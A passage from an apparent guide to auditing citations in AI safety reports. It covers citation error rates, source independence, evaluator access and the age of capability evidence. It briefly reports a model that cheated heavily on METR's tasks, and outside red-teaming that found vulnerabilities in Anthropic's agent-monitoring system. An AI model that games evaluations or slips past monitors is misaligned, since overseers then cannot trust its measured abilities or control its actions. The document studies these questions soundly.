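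Small error rates add up along a citation chain. If each link had an 8% chance of introducing a major error, and the errors were independent, a claim three links from its root source would have about a 78% chance (0.92³) of having picked up no major errors. With the 16.9% rate for all errors, the chance of having picked up none would be 57%.

These rates may not apply to expert reports on AI. The individual studies varied so much that Baethge and Jergas's model predicts a rate anywhere from 5% to 46% for a new study. Most of the studies covered peer-reviewed medical articles, and few covered reviews or documents published outside journals. Outside medicine, *MyCites* cites a study of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% did not substantiate the claim at all and another 11.1% were open to more than one reading, including the opposite one. Readers of an AI report should expect some bad citations,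 but these figures don't establish how many.

### Using language models to check citations

Language models can check citations much faster than people, but they still make many mistakes. For *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,444 citations from articles in information and library science. Three experts labelled each one accurate, a minor error or a major error. The researchers then tested 18 programs, nine of them large language models, on 144 of the citations.

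They scored the programs by *macro F1*, which combines how many cases of each kind a program finds with how often it is right when it reports one, and then averages over the three labels. A perfect score is 1. The best score without human help was 0.69, which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano both reached. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.47 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.36. (A score of 0.69 doesn't mean that 31% of the answers were wrong, because the average gives the rarer errors as much weight as the accurate citations.)

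The programs did better when a language model first rewrote the claim as a single sentence that began with "The study" and left out anything the cited paper wasn't supposed to support. The nine language models' average best score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, mainly because the rewritten claim made it easier to find the relevant passages. Human readers can rewrite the claim the same way in step 1.

Even then, the automated search missed about 36% of the sentences that the experts had marked as relevant. GPT-5-mini reached only 0.75 even when people had prepared the claim and evidence. Most of the language models were small and cheap, so stronger models may do better. The experts also sometimes disagreed with each other.

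The whole process cost about 1.2 cents per citation, so checking one citation to each of the UN panel's 386 references would cost less than $5. He and colleagues recommend using their system for screening and having experts read the citations it flags as major errors.

*CiteAudit* (2026) tests whether a reference exists, using 3,586 real references and 2,500 fabricated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught the largest share of the fabricated references, but it also rejected many real ones. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) comes closest to automating the trace. In its system, a language model follows citations through several papers, checks each step and gives a verdict.

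People still need to decide whether a document contains new data. In Greenberg's study, software could find influential papers and amplification, but identifying data and invented facts took careful reading. A person should also read the source for any claim that a policy depends on, even if the program passes it. Because He's system breaks documents into sentences, it may miss results that appear only in charts, which are common in system cards. An auditor who uses a developer's model to check claims about that developer is again relying on the vendor.

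### The "could not rule out" claim

The Second Key Update claims that developers could not rule out their models helping someone make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same claim in at least five places, with small differences. In one version the testing, rather than the developers, could not rule out the danger. Two versions specify that the help would be meaningful, and some include chemical weapons as well as biological ones. Only the version in the body of the section on biological and chemical risks has citations, which are to five company documents.

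The claim, written as one checkable sentence, is "In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons." The table traces it through the five documents. It uses Bengio and colleagues' summary of the companies' decisions and Anthropic's own account of which models received stricter safeguards.

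| Cited document | What the company did | Reason | Result of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Released Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 and Sonnet 4 under Level 2 | No definitive evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but further testing might find it | Supports the claim; new data |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Purpose of the citation unclear |
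| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | Treated it as "High capability" and activated safeguards | Precaution | Supports the claim |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 | Did the same for GPT-5-Thinking | Precaution, without "definitive evidence" | Supports the claim |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Added mitigations | The model triggered an early warning alert | Weaker: an alert, with no mention of ruling anything out |

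The citation trail is short and has no loops, since documents from 2025 could not have cited a report from February 2026. It is also good evidence of what the three companies did and the reasons they gave, which are public, but that does not establish whether the safeguards work.

The word "novices" is looser than Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help "people with basic STEM backgrounds", meaning some training in science or engineering. The difference could matter because people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). They can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic had used the looser wording before Bengio's team did. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards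 at Anthropic*, he described the risk as helping "a novice terrorist" and said the company wasn't certain the risk was real.

The evidence on the risk itself is much thinner. Anthropic's main test with people was a trial in which participants wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI companies, describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days. One group used only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and the plans were graded by the consultancy Deloitte, which is also listed among the *International AI Safety Report*'s industry reviewers. In July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, the institute listed no such trial for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

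Anthropic's system card covers this trial in a section that begins on page 93. *Claude 4*, an online primer that repeats the results, gives average scores of 25% ± 13% for the internet-only group and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times as high, and the ratio for Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, and it judged the Opus 4 result close enough that it could not rule out the higher risk level.

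If the ±13 points mark the plausible range for each group, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be as low as 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3, and as high as 76 ÷ 12, or 6.3. Those extremes are unlikely, but the trial is too small to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.8. "Could not rule out" therefore describes the result accurately, and extra safeguards were a reasonable response. The result does not measure how many more people could build a weapon.

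Bengio and colleagues come close to encouraging that mistake by calling this a "real-world uplift study". They add that it used proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity, but don't say that nobody in the trial had to make anything. Other tests in the system card also had mixed results. According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, expert testers found substantially more risk in parts of the process, but both Claude models made "critical errors" that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

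The section on biological and chemical risks cites this system card at least eight times, for Anthropic's decision, the trial and several statements about what AI models can do. These citations count as one root source.

Some evidence comes from outside the companies. Bengio's team cites a study, without the asterisk that marks industry sources, in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. That study tests knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use the advice in a laboratory. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, asks whether companies' tests measure the danger at all. The paper comes from outside the companies but is not entirely independent of the expert report, because Anson Ho is also a member of the report's writing group.

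The risk is difficult for anyone to measure directly. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and that governments classify much of the relevant data. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the results so far as mixed and includes a 2026 study that found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks.

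## Counting how many independent sources stand behind a claim

Tracing a claim back to its origins reduces a long list of citations to a few root sources. These sources may still depend on one another, because one company may have supplied data for two of them or had the power to block publication of either. An auditor therefore has to judge how much independent evidence each source adds.

### What six sources are worth

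Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds six documents that support it. Each document is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If the six are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and the odds become 81 to 1 (about 99%). If all six repeat one root source, the odds triple only once and become 1 to 3 (25%).

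Intelligence officers call a version of this mistake *circular reporting*, in which information from one source arrives through several channels and analysts mistake it for confirmation. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged that the country had mobile factories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that nearly all the information came from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

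German intelligence questioned Curveball and largely kept American officers away from him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still passed on almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that three more sources backed up this eyewitness. According to the commission, the agency had labelled one of these sources a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts kept using it. Another had supplied a single report, which he contradicted after the invasion.

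In citation terms, the Curveball case was mostly a shared root rather than a circle. British assessments also drew on his account, so agreement between the US and British governments was weaker confirmation than it looked. The analysts who relied on him most could not examine him because others controlled access to him.

### Five tests of independence

Access is one of five things to check before counting a second source as independent of a developer, or of another source.

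| Test | Question to ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Did this source measure or observe anything itself? | A policy brief repeats a score from a system card |
| Separate method | Could one flaw spoil both results? | Two evaluators use the same set of questions |
| Separate funding | Does one party pay for both, or profit from both? | An evaluator also sells the developer's product |
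| Access without conditions | Could the developer refuse, shorten or end access if it feared the result? | The developer decides how many days the test lasts |
| Freedom to publish | Could anyone with a stake in the result block or change the text? | The developer's lawyers must approve the report |

The most important test is whether a source has separate data, because a source without it adds nothing to the count. A source that fails one of the other tests usually still adds something, but less.

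Using test methods independent of the developer's can make an evaluation worse. A developer often knows best how to get full performance out of its model, so an evaluator who ignores its advice may understate what the model can do. But following that advice may lead the evaluator to share the developer's blind spots. In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which recommends ways for outsiders to design their tests. The advice may be sound, but results from evaluators who all follow it will be somewhat less independent of OpenAI.

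A test can also pass on all five counts and still measure the wrong thing. At a September briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, argued that developers' published evaluations may not represent how they use the models internally, where some safeguards are off. An outside test of the public version would have the same limitation.

### METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute

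The non-profit METR, which tests how well AI agents work on their own, is unusually frank about its own dependence. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR's informal understanding was that this review was a check for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions in response. It acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

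The evaluation only partly passes the test of separate data. METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither number. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An expert report that cited both OpenAI and METR for this conclusion would partly be citing OpenAI twice.

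METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final publication. But each company could redact its non-public information, and until it approved the use of that information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relationships affected how hard it pushed back, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

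Evaluators have recently begun to work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

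Most outside testing is short and happens just before release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The voluntary AEF-1 standard, which several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

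Apollo Research faces the same problem of access. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. For this reason, some evaluators want to test models during training, which would make them depend on developers even more. Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

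The UK AI Security Institute is more financially independent because the government funds it. But it needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, since no British law obliges them to allow it. A government may also want to stay on good terms with AI companies, for example to attract investment.

METR, a non-profit, relies on donations and accepts none from AI companies or, now, from employees of frontier developers. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, by METR's founder, describes an earlier policy that allowed some of those employees to donate. METR also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, and it acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The UK AI Security Institute also funds METR, so the two evaluators are not fully independent sources, even when they run separate tests.

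In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research calls for fair pay for evaluators and an evaluation industry modelled on larger, established ones. In accounting, the audited company normally pays the auditor, with mixed results. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Anthropic's new evaluation partner, the consultancy Accenture, has a separate deal to promote business use of Anthropic's products. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

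Philanthropic funding doesn't establish that evaluators are independent either. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. It classes 68% as internal and finds that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly backs the outside evaluators. A donor who gives because AI seems dangerous may prefer alarming results, just as a developer may prefer reassuring ones. Several evaluators with the same donor could therefore share a bias even if no company paid any of them.

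The evaluators' main defence is that conditional access is better than none. METR argues that companies can reasonably check a report for trade secrets, and that informal trials help people learn how outside assessment should work before it becomes binding. METR has not claimed to be an auditor with guaranteed access, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its earlier statement that it had no such formal arrangements.

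The results partly support this defence. METR reported that it had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up, and OpenAI approved the report's text. The vulnerabilities at Anthropic also became public. Developers therefore do allow some embarrassing findings to be published. Outsiders cannot tell how many others they blocked, or how many tests they avoided by not granting access.

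Publishing a finding doesn't mean that the company will act on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response and linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings the study could track, with binding action in only one case.

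The 86% figure would include any fault that a developer fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so companies may have acted on some of those findings. Still, a report writer who reads only company documents will rarely learn what outsiders found and what changed as a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. The evaluator's own publication is therefore usually the better source to cite, and the place to look for the terms of access.

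### When a report cites its own contributors

The UK AI Security Institute supplies most of the *International AI Safety Report*'s secretariat, and the report also cites the institute's work. The writing team controls the text, so this isn't quite self-citation, but the institute's result and the report's acceptance of it shouldn't be counted as two independent judgements. The report's asterisk marks only industry sources, so it doesn't flag this connection.

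Other evaluators have links to the report. Bengio and colleagues list Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research in the writing group and Hobbhahn, her chief executive, among the informal reviewers. Another informal reviewer, Jean-Stanislas Denain, now appears on METR's staff list. Casper belongs to the writing group, led the Belfer study and co-wrote Charnock's paper on embedded assessments. If the next edition keeps him as a writer and cites both the study and the paper, it will cite one of its own writers twice.

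To count how often a report cites its own contributors or their employers, an auditor lists everyone the report credits, adds their employers, and looks for both in the reference list. The auditor should tally works by the report's writers separately from works by reviewers or by contributors' employers, because the writers have far more control over what goes into the report. A work that fits both tallies should count only in the writers' tally.

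Suppose a chapter cites 60 works and its writers wrote 12 of them, or 20%. To interpret that figure, the auditor needs to know how much of the relevant research the writers produced. If a separate literature search finds 200 relevant works, 24 of them by the writers, their share of the field is 12%. The chapter therefore cites them about 1.7 times as often as it would if it cited them in proportion to that share. This could be favouritism, or the organisers may have recruited them because their work was unusually useful.

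The auditor should then identify the claims that depend entirely on contributors' work. If four of a chapter's 30 important claims would have no support without that work, readers know which four need checking. This is more informative than the overall percentage of citations that go to contributors, since 20 such citations on well-established points may matter less than one on a disputed point.

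Some self-citation is unavoidable. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide work on AI evaluation. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. If a report could not cite its contributors' work, it would have to omit some of the best evidence or recruit writers who had never published any.

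It can also be hard to decide whether a work is independent or vendor-sourced. In September 2026 Chan published a paper on whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. According to Gioino, his co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Bengio. If the next *International AI Safety Report* cites the paper, it will be citing its own chair, Bengio, and senior people at two developers, whether or not the citation gets an asterisk.

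### Sources that are partly independent

Most sources fall between the two extremes in the example of the six documents. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent sources they are worth:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

Here *n* is the number of sources and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, a mistake in one source does not make a mistake in another more likely. If ρ is 1, the sources are always wrong together. With six sources and a ρ of 0.8, the effective number of independent sources is 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2.

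The table applies the formula to the earlier example, which started at 10%. The last column multiplies the starting odds by 3 raised to the effective number. This is a shortcut, because statisticians designed the formula for averages of survey answers, not for odds.

| ρ | Effective number of sources | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 42% |
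| 0.8 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces the six sources to the equivalent of three independent ones. Adding more sources of the same kind doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.8, a thousand sources are equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent ones.

An auditor should merge repeats before using the formula. Suppose five of the six documents repeat one system card, and the sixth reports a separate experiment. Of the 15 possible pairs, ten have a correlation of 1 and five have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.67. The formula then gives an effective number of about 1.4, although there are two independent roots. The result is too low because the formula weights all six documents equally, which counts the system card five times.

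An auditor could in principle calculate ρ from a long record of past claims by checking how often two sources were wrong about the same claims. Weather forecasters can do this because they make predictions every day and soon learn the outcome. Claims about dangerous AI capabilities are rarer, often stay unresolved for years, and concern models that developers soon replace. The terms on which evaluators work also change, as METR's did between March and June.

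ρ is a judgement, and the five tests are the best guide to it. If two sources share all their data, ρ should be close to 1. If they fail only the funding test, it could be quite low, though probably not zero, since people in a small field read the same papers and borrow each other's methods. ρ should depend on whether the two sources would make the same mistake. Agreement alone is no reason to set it high, because two good sources will agree whenever they are both right.

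A range is more honest than a single value. For the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, OpenAI's scores and METR's assessment overlap, but METR also used the long-term trend and its own uncertain measurements. A reader might reasonably put ρ anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, which makes the two sources worth between 1.05 and 1.33 independent sources. The exact value hardly matters here, because both ends of the range are little more than one source. If the policy decision would change between the low and high values, the reader needs better evidence.

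### Measuring the overlap between reports

Readers may also want to know whether several expert reports rest on the same literature. Dawid Pieper and colleagues proposed a measure called the *corrected covered area* in 2014, for medical overviews that combine several reviews of the same trials:

```
overlap = (N − r) / (rc − r)
```

In this formula, *c* is the number of reports, *r* is the number of different sources they cite, and *N* is the total number of citations, counting each source once for every report that cites it. Suppose three reports cite 40 different sources and make 70 citations in all. If every report cited every source, there would be 120 citations, of which 120 − 40, or 80, would be repeats. The actual number of repeats is 70 − 40, or 30, so the overlap is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%.

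Pieper's team called an overlap of up to 5% slight, 6–10% moderate, 11–15% high and anything above 15% very high. On that scale, 37.5% is far above the threshold for very high. But the thresholds are a rough convention for medical reviews, where a new review is often expected to add new trials. Two competent AI reports on the same subject should share many sources, and a low overlap might mean that one missed something.

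The measure can also hide dependence when reports differ greatly in length. If one report cites 400 sources and a short brief cites 20, all of them among those 400, the overlap is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%, which counts as slight even though the brief has no source of its own. For reports of unequal length, it helps to calculate the share of the shorter one's sources that also appear in the longer one, which here is 100%.

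Finally, the formula counts two news articles about one system card as different sources. Counting root sources instead of documents corrects this. If the 40 documents in the first example traced back to 30 root sources, and the three reports used those root sources 60 times in all, the overlap would rise to (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%.

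## Checking how old the evidence is

Several independent sources can agree and still mislead a reader about the present if they all report tests of models that developers have since replaced. Tracing a claim and counting its original sources won't reveal this. An auditor also has to check when the models were tested, which the date on the cited document often doesn't show.

### Five dates for each claim

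For each important claim, the auditor records five dates: when researchers ran the test, when they published the result, when the report's writers stopped collecting evidence, when the report came out, and when somebody relied on the report. The auditor also records the newest model that the researchers tested. If a source doesn't say when the test took place, its publication date is the latest possible date, so the age calculated from it is a minimum.

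The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, states that the most capable AI systems succeed half the time at software tasks lasting just over two hours. It cites two METR documents, from March and July 2025. But the figure matches GPT-5, which METR added to its results on 6 August, according to the dated log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The report probably used a later version of one document or its data. An auditor who trusted the citation dates could have dated the measurement five months too early.

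| Stage | Date | Minimum age of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Test | No later than 6 August 2025 | |
| Publication | 6 August 2025 | 0 months |
| Report's cut-off | End of November 2025 | 4 months |
| Report's release | 3 February 2026 | 6 months |
| Day of reading | 7 October 2026 | 14 months |

Eight of the 14 months passed after the Report came out, when its writers could only publish updates. They had slightly more choice before the cut-off, because METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists that model's time horizon as 173 minutes, compared with 138 for GPT-5, but the margins of error overlap so much that leaving it out made little difference.

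A report's wording can hide the age of its evidence. Bengio and colleagues refer to "one recent study" in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%, but the study's title specifies early-2025 AI. They also write, in the present tense, that AI agents do better than people at two-hour AI research tasks but worse than people at eight-hour ones. That comparison comes from a 2024 paper on the RE-Bench benchmark.

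METR uses five RE-Bench tasks in its own tests. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 86% to 100% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR, 2026). METR added Opus 4.6 to its results 17 days after the Report came out. These scores make the 2024 result a poor guide to current models, although they don't directly test whether people still do better with eight hours.

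### A correction for steady growth

If a quantity doubles every *T* months and the evidence is *a* months old, a rough estimate of its present value is:

```
present value = old value × 2^(a/T)
```

If the evidence is eight months old and the doubling time is four months, the factor is 2², or 4. The factor depends heavily on the doubling time, *T*. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. It has published three doubling times for the 50% horizon, each fitted to a different period.

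| Models included | Doubling time | Factor after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 2.4 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 3.6 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 6.7 |

The formula can be checked against a later result. In January 2026 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes. Opus 4.6 joined METR's list 198 days after GPT-5 did, so the three doubling times predict horizons of about 7, 10 and 17 hours. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is just under 12 hours. The middle prediction was reasonably close, but METR corrected its method between the two figures, and one success is weak evidence for a formula.

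The formula requires a doubling time measured for the same quantity, and it estimates what the best current model can do, not what the tested model can do. It doesn't work for percentage scores, which can't exceed 100%, or for laws, company policies or the strength of safeguards, which have no doubling time.

Evidence also becomes impossible to check once models reach the limit of a test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

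A well-measured trend may still track the wrong thing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people it timed were a small, biased sample. If so, multiplying an old figure by four gives a larger figure with the same faults. The formula is best for deciding whether a claim is old enough to need checking. When a newer measurement exists, the auditor should use that.

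### The half-hour claim

Near the front of the Report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can now "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. "Reliably" means 80% of the time, which they concede is probably too low for many professional uses. Later sections give the task length as 25 minutes in one place and 30 in another. At the doubling times in the table above, rounding 25 up to 30 amounts to roughly one to two months of progress.

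METR plots 80% horizons on an interactive graph but doesn't print them in the page's text. The figures in circulation are 27 minutes for December 2025, then 1.5 hours for the best model in April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes in May. These fit METR's March analysis, which implies a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, but an auditor should check them against METR's downloadable data before relying on them.

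On those figures, the half-hour claim was about right when the writers stopped collecting evidence, but three months after the Report came out, it was too low by a factor of about six. The Report also assumed a seven-month doubling time and forecast that AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. That forecast became outdated just as quickly. METR had published its estimates of faster doubling in recent years on 29 January, five days before the Report's release.

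The factor of six is only approximate, because METR changed its test between the two measurements. The December figure came from 170 tasks. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the set to 228. The same GPT-5 model's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old set to 214 on the new one, an increase of 55%. The horizon for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, and the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Some of the apparent progress between December and May therefore comes from the change in tasks. Measuring that part exactly would require running the same models on both sets, and METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

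The 80% figures also depend on statistical choices. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its standard curve could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. The human completion times add more uncertainty, since METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In a discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one participant wrote that estimates of 80% horizons depend mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions.

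In METR (2026), one of the researchers who developed the measure complains that many readers overstate its precision, though he stands by the core results. He also reports that horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. The half-hour figure is clearly far too low for today's models, but an auditor shouldn't replace it with one that is precise to the minute.

### A biology trial with mid-2025 models

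Evidence on how much AI helps people is harder to update, because nobody knows how fast that help grows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots helped beginners with laboratory skills that have both medical and military uses. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

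The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

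Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

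The researchers later pooled results from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These findings suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

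Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available with just over two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. The Report had come out 15 days earlier, so Bengio's team could not have used the paper. By October 2026 the data were more than 13 months old.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not make this work easy for beginners. It is relevant to developers' statements that they could not rule out such help from the models they released that year, though it was too small to settle the question. It can't show that models released since don't make the work easy. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models, or for models combined with additional tools.

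Their observations give some idea of what might change. The chatbots often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which better models could fix. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching, and better text answers might help less with that. Users could also get better at using the chatbots, since 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse.

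Applying the doubling formula here would give nonsense. At a four-month doubling time, 13.5 months means a factor of about ten. The researchers' pooled estimate for the three main tasks would rise from 1.32-fold to almost 14-fold, implying that about 90% of beginners would now succeed. Nothing in the trial supports that conclusion, nor does the trial support writing "AI does not help novices" in the present tense.

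The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The Forum had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. Luca Righetti of METR, one of the senior authors, also informally reviewed the Report. The audit record should include both connections, although neither explains the low success rates.

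### Policies and safeguards

A description of a company's policy can go out of date within weeks. Anthropic's rewritten safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the Report came out. It dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A policymaker who relied on a description of the old pledge in March would have overstated Anthropic's commitments.

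The only way to update a claim about a company's safety policy is to open the current policy and record its version and effective date, because a summary can stay accurate while the policies behind it change. For example, Bengio's count of companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 remains true no matter what the companies later removed from them.

In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on a review by the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Readers may discount the reviewers' grades because the reviewers share many of the institute's concerns, but anyone can check the companies' documents to see whether a pledge is still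 there.

Old evidence about technical safeguards can understate or overstate how well they work now. The Second Key Update charts developer-reported results of prompt-injection attacks on models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that the success rate had been falling, so the chart may understate how well newer models resist these attacks. But each developer tested its model shortly after release, against the attacks it had at the time. If attackers have since found better methods, the chart overstates how well the tested models are protected now.

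An audit of a safeguard needs to give the date of the attack it tested as well as the date of the model. For example, some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers found that they could reverse this by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. Test results from before that discovery would still describe the model correctly but would be misleading about how safe it was to release.

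### Corrections that don't reach the report

Some figures were wrong when first published, and the correction appears only at the original source. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

A shallower curve meant a longer 50% horizon for the strongest models and a shorter 80% horizon for models generally. The fix cut recent models' 50% figures by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% figures. The Report's 50% figure of two hours was therefore probably a little high and its 80% figure of half an hour a little low, and anyone who copied these figures from the Report also copied the errors.

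Even a 20% cut would take less than half an hour off the two-hour figure. That is much less than the effect of age, so an auditor with little time should check for newer models first. For Opus 4.6, the choice of tasks also matters more than this mistake did. Without the tasks METR has made public, the model's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

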